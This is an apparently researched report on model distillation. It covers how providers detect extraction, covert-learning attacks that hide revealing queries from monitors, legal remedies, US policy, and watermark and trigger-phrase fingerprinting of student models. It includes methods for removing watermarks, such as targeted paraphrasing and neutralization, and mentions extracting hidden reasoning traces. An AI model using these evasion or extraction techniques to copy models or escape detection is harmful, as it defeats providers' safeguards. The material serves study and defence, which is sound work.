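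The provider can do much better by waiting for several flags. If false alarms are independent, only about 1 in 6,600 honest customers would get three or more flags in 100 requests, while nearly every distiller would. But false alarms often aren't independent. A company whose standard prompt resembles an extraction attempt may trigger the detector every time it uses that prompt, so it will look more suspicious the more it uses the product.

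Something like this may have happened in November 2026, although the only evidence is an anonymous post on the forum Hacker News. KIberblick's *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026) reports that the poster's company had 24 hours to show Anthropic that it wasn't distilling Claude. The poster said that the company trains no models, and suspected that the cause was its automated tests, which run whenever it changes its AI settings. The poster didn't publish Anthropic's message, and Anthropic had not commented two days later. The explanation is plausible, because such tests send the same structured prompts repeatedly, as a distiller might, but a distiller could also give this explanation falsely.

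A customer in this position can describe its tests, but it can't prove that the outputs were never used to train a model. If a company depends on one provider's API, its products could stop working while it argues its case, so a fair process would need to include human review and allow more than a day to reply.

### Attacks that look like ordinary use

Detectors work best on distillers who behave differently from other customers. Theory suggests that some attackers can hide the difference completely, at least from a monitor that looks only at queries.

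Karchmer (2023), in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, asks when such a monitor can guarantee that nobody copies a model. If a model is too hard to learn from the kind of queries that honest customers send, the monitor can protect it by blocking everyone whose queries look different. Attackers can then send only honest-looking queries, which aren't enough to learn the model.

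This protection fails if an attacker can hide revealing queries inside honest-looking ones. Ran Canetti and Karchmer had shown how to do this in their earlier work on *covert learning*. For example, suppose a model takes a string of bits and adds up a few of them using ⊕, a form of addition in which 1 + 1 = 0. The attacker doesn't know which bits the model adds. It wants the model's answer $f(q)$ to a revealing query $q$, but sending $q$ would expose the attack.

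Instead, it sends many random strings $a_1, a_2, \ldots$ and then one more:

$$b = q \oplus e \oplus \bigoplus_{i \in S} a_i$$

Here $S$ is a secret selection of the random strings, and $e$ is a string of noise that contains few 1s. Because the model only adds bits, its answer to $b$ is

$$f(b) = f(q) \oplus f(e) \oplus \bigoplus_{i \in S} f(a_i)$$

The attacker already has the answers to the random strings and can cancel them out. The noise usually misses the few bits that $f$ depends on, so $f(e)$ is usually 0 and $f(q)$ remains. Repeating the process with fresh strings corrects the occasional error. To a monitor that doesn't know $S$, the string $b$ looks as random as the other strings.

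Karchmer proves that, under several conditions, no efficient monitor of this type can reliably stop extraction while letting honest customers through. This holds even for small decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions.

- The monitor judges customers by their queries, and its running time grows no faster than a polynomial.
- It has to accept queries that look like honest use, which in this setting means random inputs.
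- The "learning parity with noise" problem is hard, even for algorithms with subexponential running time. This is the problem of finding the secret selection $S$ from noisy sums like the one above. Cryptographers widely believe that it is hard, but nobody has proved it.

The result rules out a general guarantee for monitors of this type, but it doesn't provide an attack on Claude or GPT. Customers of a language model send meaningful prompts instead of random bits, and nobody can combine two essay prompts and later subtract one answer to recover the other. Providers also look at payments, IP addresses and the timing of requests, which the theorem leaves out, so a distiller whose prompts look innocent could still be caught because 500 accounts share a credit card.

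Distillers of language models can avoid detection more simply by sending prompts from real users. According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek sent their own customers' live conversations, some containing sensitive information, to Claude and trained on its responses. Real people wrote these prompts for ordinary reasons, so a classifier can find little suspicious in their content, and the provider has to identify the company behind the account.

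Even that doesn't help when the distiller never opens an account. ClawBeat reports that some laboratories bought transcripts from resellers. A reseller that passes a customer's questions to Claude can keep a copy of every exchange and sell it later. The customer may not intend to distill anything, and the provider sees only that customer's questions. The provider could cut off the reseller, but that would also cut off everyone who used the service just to get access to Claude. SCSP points out that using such a service doesn't prove that a customer is distilling.

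A distiller that buys transcripts gets only the reasoning that the provider showed the original customer. It also can't choose the questions, so it might get thousands of requests for help with email and very few of the hard programming tasks it wanted. The live conversations that Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly sent have the same problem, though a company can select which ones to send.

Blocking also has to work across the industry. Anthropic warns that distillers will otherwise move to whichever strong model has the weakest protection. CNAS adds that once one Chinese developer has copied an ability, others can distill it from that developer's models without using an American API. If the first developer publishes its weights, the American provider can't stop this by blocking accounts.

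## Contract terms and law against training on outputs

A provider can also give everyone normal text and forbid customers to train on it. Honest users then lose nothing in quality or speed, and the provider doesn't have to catch distillation while it is happening, because it can sue after the copy appears. But the ban deters only rivals who fear losing in court. Suppose a rival saves $5 million by distilling and sees a 2% chance of paying damages (both figures are invented). The damages would have to exceed $250 million for the rival to expect to lose money on average.

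Most large providers' contract terms prohibit training on their models' outputs. It is much less certain that a court would enforce these terms, and no court has yet had to decide.

### What the terms forbid

Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, collected the main clauses in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025). The table gives short extracts from the clauses they reproduce, with the date of each version.

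| Terms | Version | What customers may not do with the service or its outputs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 | "develop models that compete with OpenAI" |
| Google, Gemini API | February 2025 | "develop models that compete with the Services" |
| Anthropic, consumer terms | May 2024 | develop competing products, including to train "any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models" |
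| Microsoft, Copilot | July 2024 | "create, train or improve (directly or indirectly) any other AI service" |
| Meta, Llama 2 | July 2023 | "improve any other large language model" |

Providers can change this wording at any time, but they have kept the rule. *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, a July 2026 analysis by the legal newsletter Legal Layer, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and SpaceXAI all bar customers from using outputs to build a competing model.

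The clauses differ most in how much ordinary work they cover. Suppose a shop uses a model to label 10,000 customer emails, then trains a small email sorter on the labels. The sorter probably doesn't compete with OpenAI or the Gemini API, although both can sort emails. Microsoft's clause has no competition test, so the shop would break it if the sorter counts as an "AI service". Anthropic's clause is ambiguous because "including" could mean that all model training counts as competition, or only the training of models that compete.

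Some developers of open-weight models have dropped the restriction. Since Llama 3.1, Meta has let people train other models on Llama's outputs if they put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name. Google's licenses for the first three generations of Gemma required anyone who distilled it to put the new model under Google's terms, even if they had got the outputs from someone else's dataset. But Google released Gemma 4 under the standard Apache 2.0 license, which freely allows distillation.

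### Breach of contract

To win damages for breach of contract, a provider would have to prove that the rival accepted the terms, broke them and caused it a loss.

Acceptance is easy to show for someone who opened an account in their own name. US courts generally enforce terms that a user clicked to accept and don't enforce terms that are merely posted on a website. A notice beside the sign-in button falls in between, as a federal appeals court explained in *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025). Henderson and Lemley found that Anthropic required new users to accept its terms, while ChatGPT relied on a notice.

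A provider's terms are harder to enforce against a rival that buys access through a reseller, because it was the reseller who accepted them. The provider would have to show that the reseller was acting for the rival. Someone who downloads a public collection of ChatGPT conversations may not have accepted any terms. Meta lost a similar case in 2024 against Bright Data, a company that scraped public Facebook and Instagram data. The court found that Meta's terms didn't cover scraping by someone who hadn't logged in.

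To prove a breach of a clause against training on outputs, the provider must show that the rival trained on them, which it can't do from its own logs. The logs are better evidence of breaches of other clauses, such as those against automated extraction or getting around usage limits.

The provider's loss may be the hardest part of a breach claim to prove. A distiller pays for its queries, so the provider profits from the breach at first. Its loss comes later, when customers leave for the copy, and it would have to distinguish them from customers who left because the rival had good engineers or low prices. The provider could instead ask for an injunction, but a court order to stop collecting text would not affect a model whose weights are already public. A judgment against a Chinese laboratory is also worth little unless the laboratory has assets the court can reach.

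Providers have written the rest of the contract in their own favor. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) examines the terms of 86 AI tools. Most let the provider change the terms at any time and require customers to bring disputes where the provider is based. About half require arbitration, but many of those exempt intellectual property disputes, which would let a provider take them to court. It is unclear whether a claim about distillation fits that exemption, since the provider may own no intellectual property in the model's output.

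Clauses against building competing models also carry a risk under competition law. A company may usually refuse to deal with a rival, but courts are more suspicious when it agrees to deal only if the customer doesn't compete. In *Crowder v. LinkedIn* (2024), a federal court allowed a case alleging that LinkedIn gave better API access to companies that agreed not to compete with it. Henderson and Lemley therefore expect clauses against competing models to do worse in court than clauses against harmful uses.

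### Copyright in machine-written text

Copyright would solve some of these problems, because it binds people who never accepted any terms. But a provider would have to prove that it owns a copyright in the outputs and that the rival copied protected expression.

A developer's copyright claim over copied outputs would probably fail on ownership. US copyright requires a human author, and a model's raw output has none. If a customer contributed enough to an output for it to be copyrighted, the customer would more likely be the owner. OpenAI's terms also assign its rights in the output to the user, which makes it awkward for the company to sue the user for copying it.

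A provider owns copyright in its software, but a distiller never sees it. The weights may not be protected by copyright, since a court could treat them as purely functional. Henderson and Lemley consider whether a company could train its model to memorize text the company wrote, then argue that the model contains a copyrighted work. They doubt that any company would try this. Authors suing AI companies already argue that models contain their books, and a provider making the same argument would help their case.

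Fair use, which allows some copying without permission, causes a similar conflict, because an AI company that attacked a distiller's fair-use defense would be attacking one it needs itself. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (February 2025), a federal judge in Delaware ruled that Ross's use of legal summaries to train a competing research tool was not fair use. Later that year, judges in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* treated training a generative model as highly transformative, which favors fair use. A distiller trains a generative model, as Anthropic and Meta did, but it does so to build a competitor, as Ross did.

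Patents don't help either. Sokhansanj points out that distillation doesn't by itself copy a patented method, and that the leading laboratories haven't claimed it does.

### Whether copyright law displaces the contract

The absence of copyright may also weaken the contract claim. In the United States, state law governs contracts, and federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, which lawyers call preemption. Congress decided which works people may control through copyright and which anyone may copy. A defendant can argue that a company shouldn't be able to use standard terms to restrict the copying of text that federal law leaves free to copy.

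Courts disagree about this argument. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court enforced a license that restricted the use of data that copyright didn't protect. The usual reasoning is that a contract binds only the people who agree to it, whereas a copyright binds everyone. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), another appeals court enforced a contractual ban on reverse engineering. But in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California held that copyright law displaced X's contract claims over the scraping and sale of public posts.

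Courts have applied preemption to facts contained in written works, even though facts have no human author. The 2024 preprint of *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* gives this as a reason to doubt an argument a provider might make, that preemption doesn't apply to text without a human author because such text falls outside copyright altogether. The preprint also notes that no case had directly decided whether machine-written text falls within copyright's zone.

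The provider's better argument is that customers may copy and publish the text and have promised only not to use it to build a rival, so the terms don't restrict copying. But that promise looks more like an agreement not to compete than a copyright, which raises the problem with competition law again. Henderson and Lemley expect courts to throw out the clauses against competition and many of the restraints on copying.

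### Trade secrets

A provider bringing a trade-secret claim would have to identify information that is valuable because it is secret, show reasonable efforts to protect that information, and prove that the rival obtained it by improper means. The Supreme Court said in *Kewanee Oil* (1974) that reverse engineering is not improper, and the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act now has an explicit exception for it.

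Legal Layer makes the best case that a developer could still sue for trade secret misappropriation. The reverse engineering exception protects someone who buys a product outright and takes it apart, but an API customer has only a conditional right to use the outputs. On this view, a customer who knowingly breaks a term that bans distillation loses the exception, and one who also uses false accounts has obtained the secret by improper means. The secret would be what the model learned, as stored in its weights, and the rival would have taken it through the outputs.

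The closest precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a competitor used bots to collect tens of millions of quotes from a public life-insurance website. Anyone could get a single quote for free, but an appeals court held in 2020 that taking so many could amount to stealing the database behind them. The court upheld the competitor's liability in another appeal in 2024.

A distiller, though, infers a model's behavior from its outputs rather than rebuilding a database, and that is close to the ordinary meaning of reverse engineering. Sokhansanj adds that a provider can hardly call an output secret when it gives the same kind of output to anyone with an account. Legal Layer concedes that no court has tested its theory.

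The trade-secret argument is stronger for hidden reasoning. Sokhansanj wrote in July 2026 that the case would be different if distillers had obtained full nonpublic reasoning, but that there was no evidence that they had. In September, OpenAI described a campaign that got its models to reproduce such reasoning. Providers now encrypt the reasoning and tie it to a conversation, which would help them show that they made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. A court would still have to decide whether getting a model to reveal its reasoning counts as improper means. Sokhansanj mentions one lawsuit that might have answered this, because it included a trade-secret claim based on jailbreaking, but the parties settled first.

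The EU's Trade Secrets Directive permits reverse engineering but lets a contract forbid it. A separate EU rule allows companies to mine copyrighted works for training if they have lawful access and the owner has not opted out.

### Computer-access law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US law against hacking, and it allows both lawsuits and criminal charges. A provider or prosecutor would have to prove that the distiller accessed a computer without authorization, or accessed parts of it that were off limits.

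Training on a model's outputs does not by itself violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the Act as turning on which parts of a system a user may access, not on the user's purpose. A customer who logs in normally and trains on the answers has breached the contract but hasn't accessed anything off limits.

A laboratory that returns under false names after a provider closes its accounts is in a different position, because it is evading a decision to shut it out. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld convictions of people who had entered other people's credentials on a public state website to extract protected records. Sokhansanj thinks this route is more promising than trade-secret law. The provider would need evidence connecting the new accounts to the banned customer, and Anthropic and OpenAI already collect this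 kind of evidence.

A win would punish the rival for how it gained access. It wouldn't establish that training on the text was unlawful, so it wouldn't help against someone who obtained the same text honestly.

### What providers have done so far

According to Henderson and Lemley, no model developer had sought damages or an injunction to enforce its terms by early 2025. None of the large providers appears to have sued over distillation since. They have banned accounts, changed their products and asked the government to act.

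OpenAI complained to the House Select Committee on China in February 2026. According to Legal Layer, it accused a rival of profiting from models that had cost OpenAI billions of dollars to develop, and said it had found signs that someone was disguising the collection of its outputs. In June, Anthropic wrote to lawmakers about Alibaba, Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*. According to KFBK News Radio's *U.S. AI Giant Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Extracting Claude Capabilities* (2026), Anthropic urged Congress to penalize such extraction.

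Providers have reasons not to sue even if they might win. A loss would publicly show that the clause is unenforceable, so it would no longer deter cautious customers. The defendant could also demand documents about how the provider got its own training data. And the rivals that providers most want to stop are in China, where a US judgment has the least effect. The terms probably restrain law-abiding American companies most, because those companies have assets to lose and lawyers who read the terms.

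### What the US government has done

In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House classed foreign distillation campaigns as a threat to national security. It also judged the CFAA and the Defend Trade Secrets Act inadequate against large-scale extraction, according to *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026). *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in July a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build its Kimi K3 model.

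The main bill is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved without opposition. It would create a public list of foreign companies that extract American models and provide for sanctions. It had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) urged Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

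The bill's critics object that it relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service. These are private contracts that differ between companies, and a company can rewrite its own at will, so a provider could in effect change who is liable to federal sanctions. 何 reports a proposal to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction of a model's abilities. The critics also want explicit protection for open-source development and safety research, and a public summary of the evidence for each company on the list, since the government might otherwise rely on the accusing company's word.

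A milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, followed in October. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, points out that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing of open models.

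The government could also use the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the foreign companies on it. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but that by June 2026 the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In November the administration listed Apex, Alibaba's unit in Singapore, over the alleged diversion of restricted chips, not distillation (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*). Alibaba denies that Apex diverted any chips and says it will fight the listing.

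Sokhansanj thinks sanctions may work better as punishment than as a way to stop distillation. A laboratory that loses access to American chips can still buy transcripts from a reseller, though it may benefit less from them if it has less computing power for RL.

### Whether distillation is wrong

Many critics say there is nothing to punish, because the customer paid for the text and learning from it is an ordinary use. Henderson and Lemley compare the providers' position to a dictionary publisher trying to control how readers use the words they look up. American companies also distill one another's models. In the *Musk v. Altman* trial, Elon Musk acknowledged under oath that xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models and said that AI companies generally do this.

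Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method. It objects to fraudulent accounts, to breaches of its terms and regional restrictions, and to copies unlikely to keep its safeguards. The NSA, CISA and FBI make a similar distinction in their joint advisory. This distinction gives a good reason to object when a company has opened thousands of accounts under false names, since nobody needs those for ordinary use. It doesn't explain why a customer who pays under its own name shouldn't train a model on what it bought.

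For that, the companies need an argument about incentives. Representative Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the October bill, fears that China could stay 6 to 12 months behind the United States for 5 to 10% of the cost, then overtake it when American investment falters. If copying is that cheap, companies have less reason to pay for the original research. Patents exist to address the same problem, but unlike a ban in the terms of service, they expire and require the inventor to publish the invention.

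Critics also call the companies hypocritical, because they trained their own models on other people's work without permission. The government faces a similar criticism. On September 1, 2026, the Justice Department told a court in the *New York Times* case that OpenAI's training on copyrighted text was fair use, and that requiring licenses for everything would make training impossible. Eight days later, three federal agencies condemned Chinese companies for training on American outputs. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, argues that the government's two positions are inconsistent.

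OpenAI can perhaps legally defend training on newspaper articles while forbidding its customers to train on its models' outputs, because the two disputes involve different law. Newspapers have copyright in their articles but generally no contract with the AI companies. The AI companies rely on contracts with their customers, since they probably have no copyright in the outputs. A judge could therefore rule for or against OpenAI in both disputes without contradiction. The moral complaint about a double standard is harder to answer. If learning from a newspaper's articles is fair because the result is new and useful, the same could be said of learning from a model's answers.

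Broad rules would also affect people who aren't copying anyone's product. Researchers who study distillation have to train student models on the outputs of commercial models, and developers use larger models to label data or write practice problems for smaller ones. Henderson and Lemley warn that the terms discourage good-faith research and give companies something like a copyright in text that nobody owns. Sokhansanj adds that the leading laboratories learned from published research, open-source software and their own users. Letting them forbid others to learn from their models would concentrate the industry further.

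The providers' concern about safeguards is the strongest reason for a legal limit, since the harm from a dangerous copy would fall on the public. The strength of that reason depends on how much distillation contributes to dangerous abilities. Sokhansanj observes that DeepSeek had far fewer reported exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax, yet built some of China's best models. He wants the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to measure the effect before Congress adopts stronger rules. OpenAI later measured part of this effect and found that full reasoning traces from defensive work made a student model better at attacking software than summaries did.

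### Punishing fraudulent access instead

Sokhansanj proposes targeting the fraud rather than the training itself. The government would help providers share information about false accounts and resellers, and would exempt this cooperation between rivals from competition law. An existing exemption for cybersecurity information might have covered some of this, but it was due to expire on September 30, 2026. Prosecutors and providers would use the CFAA against people who return after a ban, and trade-secret law where someone had taken a secret.

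This avoids most of the untested legal questions. A court would have to decide only whether the defendant lied to get access or evaded a block, not who owns a model's answers or whether copyright law displaces a contract. The shop with its email sorter and the researcher with a normal account could also carry on.

The proposal would also allow some distillation. A rival could train on conversations that users had published, or send its own customers' questions through an account in its own name until the provider closed the account. For Sokhansanj, who wants to preserve competition, this is mostly a reason to prefer the proposal. A government worried about a dangerous ability would see it as a gap, because a copy made without deception would be just as capable as one made with it.

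## Tracing a copied model back to its teacher

A provider can also accept that some customers will copy its model, and try to prove it afterwards. It can't tell from its logs who trained on its text, but a watermark in the text might reveal this if student models inherit the pattern.

### Counting marked words

Much of the research uses a watermark that Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Before the teacher writes each word (strictly, each token), a program combines a secret key with the preceding word or two and uses the result to mark a fixed share of the vocabulary, say 25%. The teacher is then slightly more likely to choose a marked word. A word may be marked in one place and unmarked in another, so readers see no pattern, but anyone with the key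 can recompute the marks and count how many marked words the text contains.

Text written without the key contains marked words only by chance. The test measures how far the count exceeds what chance would give:

$$z = \frac{g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

$T$ is the number of words, $g$ is the number of marked ones, and $\gamma$ is the marked share of the vocabulary. In 10,000 words with $\gamma = 0.25$, we expect 2,500 marked words, with a standard deviation of about 43. A count of 2,650 gives a $z$ of about 3.5. A model that had never seen marked text would score that high about once in 3,700 tests (a p-value of about 0.0003). If the marked share stayed at 26.5%, $z$ would rise from 1.1 at 1,000 words to 11 at 100,000, so even a faint pattern can become strong evidence if the provider collects enough text.

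Claude's watermark doesn't favor any word overall. Normally, a random number determines whether the model writes "overcast" or "grey". With the watermark, that number comes from a key and a few preceding words (Anthropic, *How Claude's text watermark works*, 2026). Anthropic adopted this method, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, to comply with the EU's AI Act. In *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic commits to marking text from every model it launches in the EU on or after August 2, 2026.

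Anthropic found no effect of the watermark on the quality of Claude's answers and a negligible effect on speed, which is a large advantage over antidistillation sampling (ADS). But the watermark needs places where two words would work equally well. Factual passages and code have few such places, and coding is one of the abilities distillers most want to copy.

### How a student picks up the pattern

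*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) showed that a student can inherit a watermark without its trainer knowing. The paper calls watermarked text "radioactive" because it contaminates the models trained on it. The watermark's key stays the same, so a given phrase always favors the same next words. If the teacher writes "result" after "as a" more often than it otherwise would, the student learns this preference. A student can also learn watermarks like Claude's, because the same few words produce the same random number each time.

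The student learns these preferences only for phrases that appeared in its training text. Sander and colleagues therefore prompted the suspect model with text similar to what it might have trained on and scored only the words that followed phrases common in the teacher's output.

"Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive" tests whether a model trained on watermarked text carries detectable traces of the watermark. In the main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model wrote 100,000 instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens. The student, an older Llama model, trained on mixtures of watermarked and unwatermarked text. Given access to the student's weights but not its training data, the test produced a p-value below 0.00001 when only 5% of the text was watermarked. With only query access, the test needed about 10%, and the student had to write about 1.5 million tokens. If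 the provider had kept the exact text that the student trained on, 1% was enough.

This test would flag innocent developers if it counted phrases that a model repeats from its prompt. Prompts written by the teacher contain marked phrases, and any model tends to repeat some of them. When Sander and colleagues counted these repeats, models that had never trained on marked text got an average p-value below $10^{-30}$. When they excluded the repeats, the p-values were about what chance would give.

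Later results depend heavily on which watermark is used. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that one watermark was clearly detected when 6.6% of the data was marked, but that students didn't inherit another at all. Watermarks that depend on more of the preceding words are harder to find, because longer phrases recur less often.

Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, developed a test for copying that works without counting marked words. They compute the direction in which a small, unrelated model's weights would have to change to make text from the suspect model more likely. They do the same for text that the teacher writes with its real watermark key and with each of 999 decoy keys. After removing the directions that ordinary models share, they rank the 1,000 keys by how closely their directions match the suspect's.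 If the real key ranks first, the p-value is 1 in 1,000.

They tried the new test on 1,200 student models with up to 8.2 billion parameters, at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. With the easiest watermark setting, it detected 79% of the students, compared with 29% for Sander and colleagues' test. With the hardest setting, it detected 45%, compared with 1.3% for theirs. Most of the students the new test missed had failed to learn the task, so there was little reason to trace them.

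A watermark test has to cover the subject the student was trained on. When Chang and colleagues tested students trained on mathematics, the watermark appeared in answers to similar mathematics problems but hardly at all in code or conversation. A negative result in one subject therefore doesn't rule out copying in another.

### Choosing marks that a student will learn

Ordinary watermarks are chosen without regard to how students learn. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey et al., 2026) adapts ADS to choose marks that a student is likely to pick up. The provider uses the proxy student to find words that would make a student write more marked words later, rather than words that would make the student worse at a task.

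Let $G$ be the set of marked words at some point in the text and $p_P(a)$ the proxy's probability for word $a$. The proxy's total probability of choosing a marked word is

$$L = \sum_{b \in G} p_P(b)$$

The provider wants training on its text to raise $L$. Under the simplifying assumption that all changes in the proxy's scores matter equally, the value of writing $a$ is

$$\Delta(a) = p_P(a)\,\big(\mathbb{1}[a \in G] - L\big)$$

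where $\mathbb{1}[a \in G]$ is 1 if $a$ is marked and 0 otherwise. The teacher adds $\lambda\Delta(a)$ to its own preference for each word, as in ADS. This requires running the proxy once per word instead of twice.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the proxy gives "so" 50%, "therefore" 30%, "thus" 19.9% and "ergo" 0.1%, and that the key marks "therefore" and "ergo". $L$ is then 0.301. The formula boosts "therefore" by 0.21 and "ergo" by 0.0007, and it penalizes "so" by 0.15. An ordinary watermark would boost "therefore" and "ergo" equally. The larger boost to "ergo" would make the text odder, and the student would learn little from it because it gives that word almost no probability.

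On grade-school problems from GSM8K, with the teacher equally accurate under both methods, fingerprinting gave a p-value of 0.01 and the ordinary watermark gave 0.09. These p-values look weak partly because Xu and colleagues use a very cautious formula, which would give 0.011 instead of 0.0003 for the earlier example with 2,650 marked words. They also trained 100 students on marked text and 100 on normal text. In the most realistic case, where the student is unknown and reachable only through its API, fingerprinting detected 55% of the students trained on marked text without a false alarm, while the ordinary watermark detected 24%. But 100 students trained on normal text are too few to establish a false alarm rate much below 3%, and a provider making public accusations would want a far lower rate.

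The larger problem is that marking makes the teacher less accurate for customers. At these settings, the teacher solved 67% of the problems with fingerprinting and 66% with the ordinary watermark. Savani and colleagues measured about 90% for the same teacher without a defense. Few customers would accept that loss, so Xu and colleagues suggest marking only the responses sent to suspected distillers. The provider would again need a good way to detect distillers, because the evidence weakened as the marked share of the training data fell.

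A provider may not need to lower output quality to trace a copied model, because Chang and colleagues' test also works on watermarks like Claude's, which don't reduce quality. The two studies used different training data and student models, so their detection rates aren't directly comparable.

### Secret phrases and marked grades

Ma and colleagues, who rewrote reasoning traces to make them less useful for training, also used a rewriter to plant a watermark. The rewriter inserts a secret trigger and its paired target into 10% of the traces. A student model trained on these traces learns to produce the target when the trigger appears, so the provider can test a suspected copy by asking it a few questions that contain the trigger.

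| Student | Detected, 5 questions | Detected, 20 questions | False alarms, 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55% | 99% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98% | 100% | 0% |

Detecting this watermark takes far fewer queries than counting marked words. The teacher's accuracy rose from 88.8% to 91.0%, much as it did under the rewriting defense. The watermark remained detectable after paraphrasing, filtering and a method designed to remove statistical watermarks. All three made the students less accurate.

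Ma and colleagues assume that the distiller doesn't know the phrase. But a phrase in 10% of 5,000 traces appears 500 times, and a distiller could search for strings that are much more common in the collected text than elsewhere. Once found, a single phrase is easy to delete, unlike a pattern spread over thousands of ordinary word choices. The provider could use many phrases, but each would then appear less often and the student might not learn it.

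A rival that collects only a model's grades gets no text that could carry a watermark. Sun and colleagues found no trace of their teacher's watermark in student models that had copied its judgments. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) puts the watermark in the scores instead. Students trained on those scores picked up detectable habits in how they laid out answers and which solution methods they used. The habits were still detectable after further training, but deliberate attempts to remove them made them weaker.

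### Removing the watermark

Pan and colleagues tested whether a distiller could remove the watermark from a student without losing what the student had learned. They had a 9-billion-parameter teacher write 200,000 questions and answers, trained a Llama student on them, and tried three countermeasures. The first was an ordinary paraphrase of the training text, and the second was a paraphrase that also avoided words the watermark seemed to make more likely. The third, neutralization, left the training text unchanged and made those words less likely when the trained student generated text. The table gives median p-values, where a small number means that the test still detected the watermark.

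| Watermark | Preceding words used | Tokens tested | No removal | Paraphrase | Targeted paraphrase | Neutralization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchenbauer | 1 | 30,000 | $10^{-78}$ | $10^{-7}$ | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Kirchenbauer | 2 | 1 million | $10^{-23}$ | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| SynthID-Text | 1 | 30,000 | $10^{-28}$ | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| SynthID-Text | 2 | 1 million | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

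Pan and colleagues conclude that targeted paraphrasing and neutralization both remove the watermark completely, and that neutralization does so without making the student worse. The table supports this for targeted paraphrasing, but less convincingly for neutralization when the watermark uses one preceding word. In the first row, the p-value fell from 0.10 with 10,000 tokens to 0.03 with 20,000 and 0.01 with 30,000, as we would expect if a faint watermark remained. If the trend continued, 300,000 tokens would give a $z$ of about 7, which would be overwhelming evidence that the watermark was still there.

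The last row matters more for current products, because Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text and uses "a few" preceding words. With two preceding words, the older test found nothing in a million tokens, even though nobody had tried to remove the watermark. Chang and colleagues' test detected 96% of students at its hardest SynthID-Text setting, with a 1% false alarm rate. The student had therefore probably learned a pattern that the older test missed.

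Mixing in other text also weakens the evidence. With a hard watermark setting, Chang and colleagues detected students no better than chance when 10% or less of the traces were marked, but detected more than 90% of them when 75% were. Sander and colleagues succeeded with only 5 to 10% marked. The amount of marked text probably matters as well as its share. Chang and colleagues' students trained on only 1,900 traces, so 10% was 190 traces, while Sander and colleagues' 10% was over a million tokens. Pan and colleagues found that different watermarks can interfere with one another, which is another difficulty when a student has several teachers.

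Further training, which a rival might well do anyway, can hide the watermark even when no one is trying to remove it. Sander and colleagues trained a student further on text written by people, and the p-value rose from about $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-8}$, which is still strong evidence. Chang and colleagues trained their students further on unmarked reasoning traces. Detection fell from nearly 100% to about 1%, the rate expected by chance, while accuracy on GSM8K rose by 1 to 5 points.

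RL did much less to prevent detection. Chang and colleagues' test still detected every student after RL on mathematics, logic puzzles or instruction following, at a false alarm rate of 5%. However, judging by the reported percentages, each test seems to have used only about 7 to 15 students, and the RL changed their accuracy on GSM8K by less than 3 points. The longer RL that a serious rival would run could change a model much more. Xu and colleagues didn't test their fingerprint after RL, and Ma and colleagues tested their phrases only after supervised fine-tuning.

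### Evidence without a watermark

A provider that didn't mark its text has to rely on what the student happened to copy. The obvious evidence is a model that calls itself Claude or ChatGPT when asked who made it. Distillation could explain this, but so could training on web pages, many of which contain conversations in which a chatbot gives its name. DeepSeek gave a similar explanation for the OpenAI answers in its training data. A careful distiller can delete the teacher's name before training, so a student that never uses the name may still be a copy.

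Style has the same weaknesses. Gudibande and colleagues' imitation of ChatGPT used lists almost exactly as often as ChatGPT did, which would suggest ChatGPT was the teacher if no other model wrote that way. But Anthropic notes that AI models in general tend to overuse the word "quietly" and the construction "this isn't X, it's Y". Shared habits like these can show that a student learned from a chatbot, but not which one.

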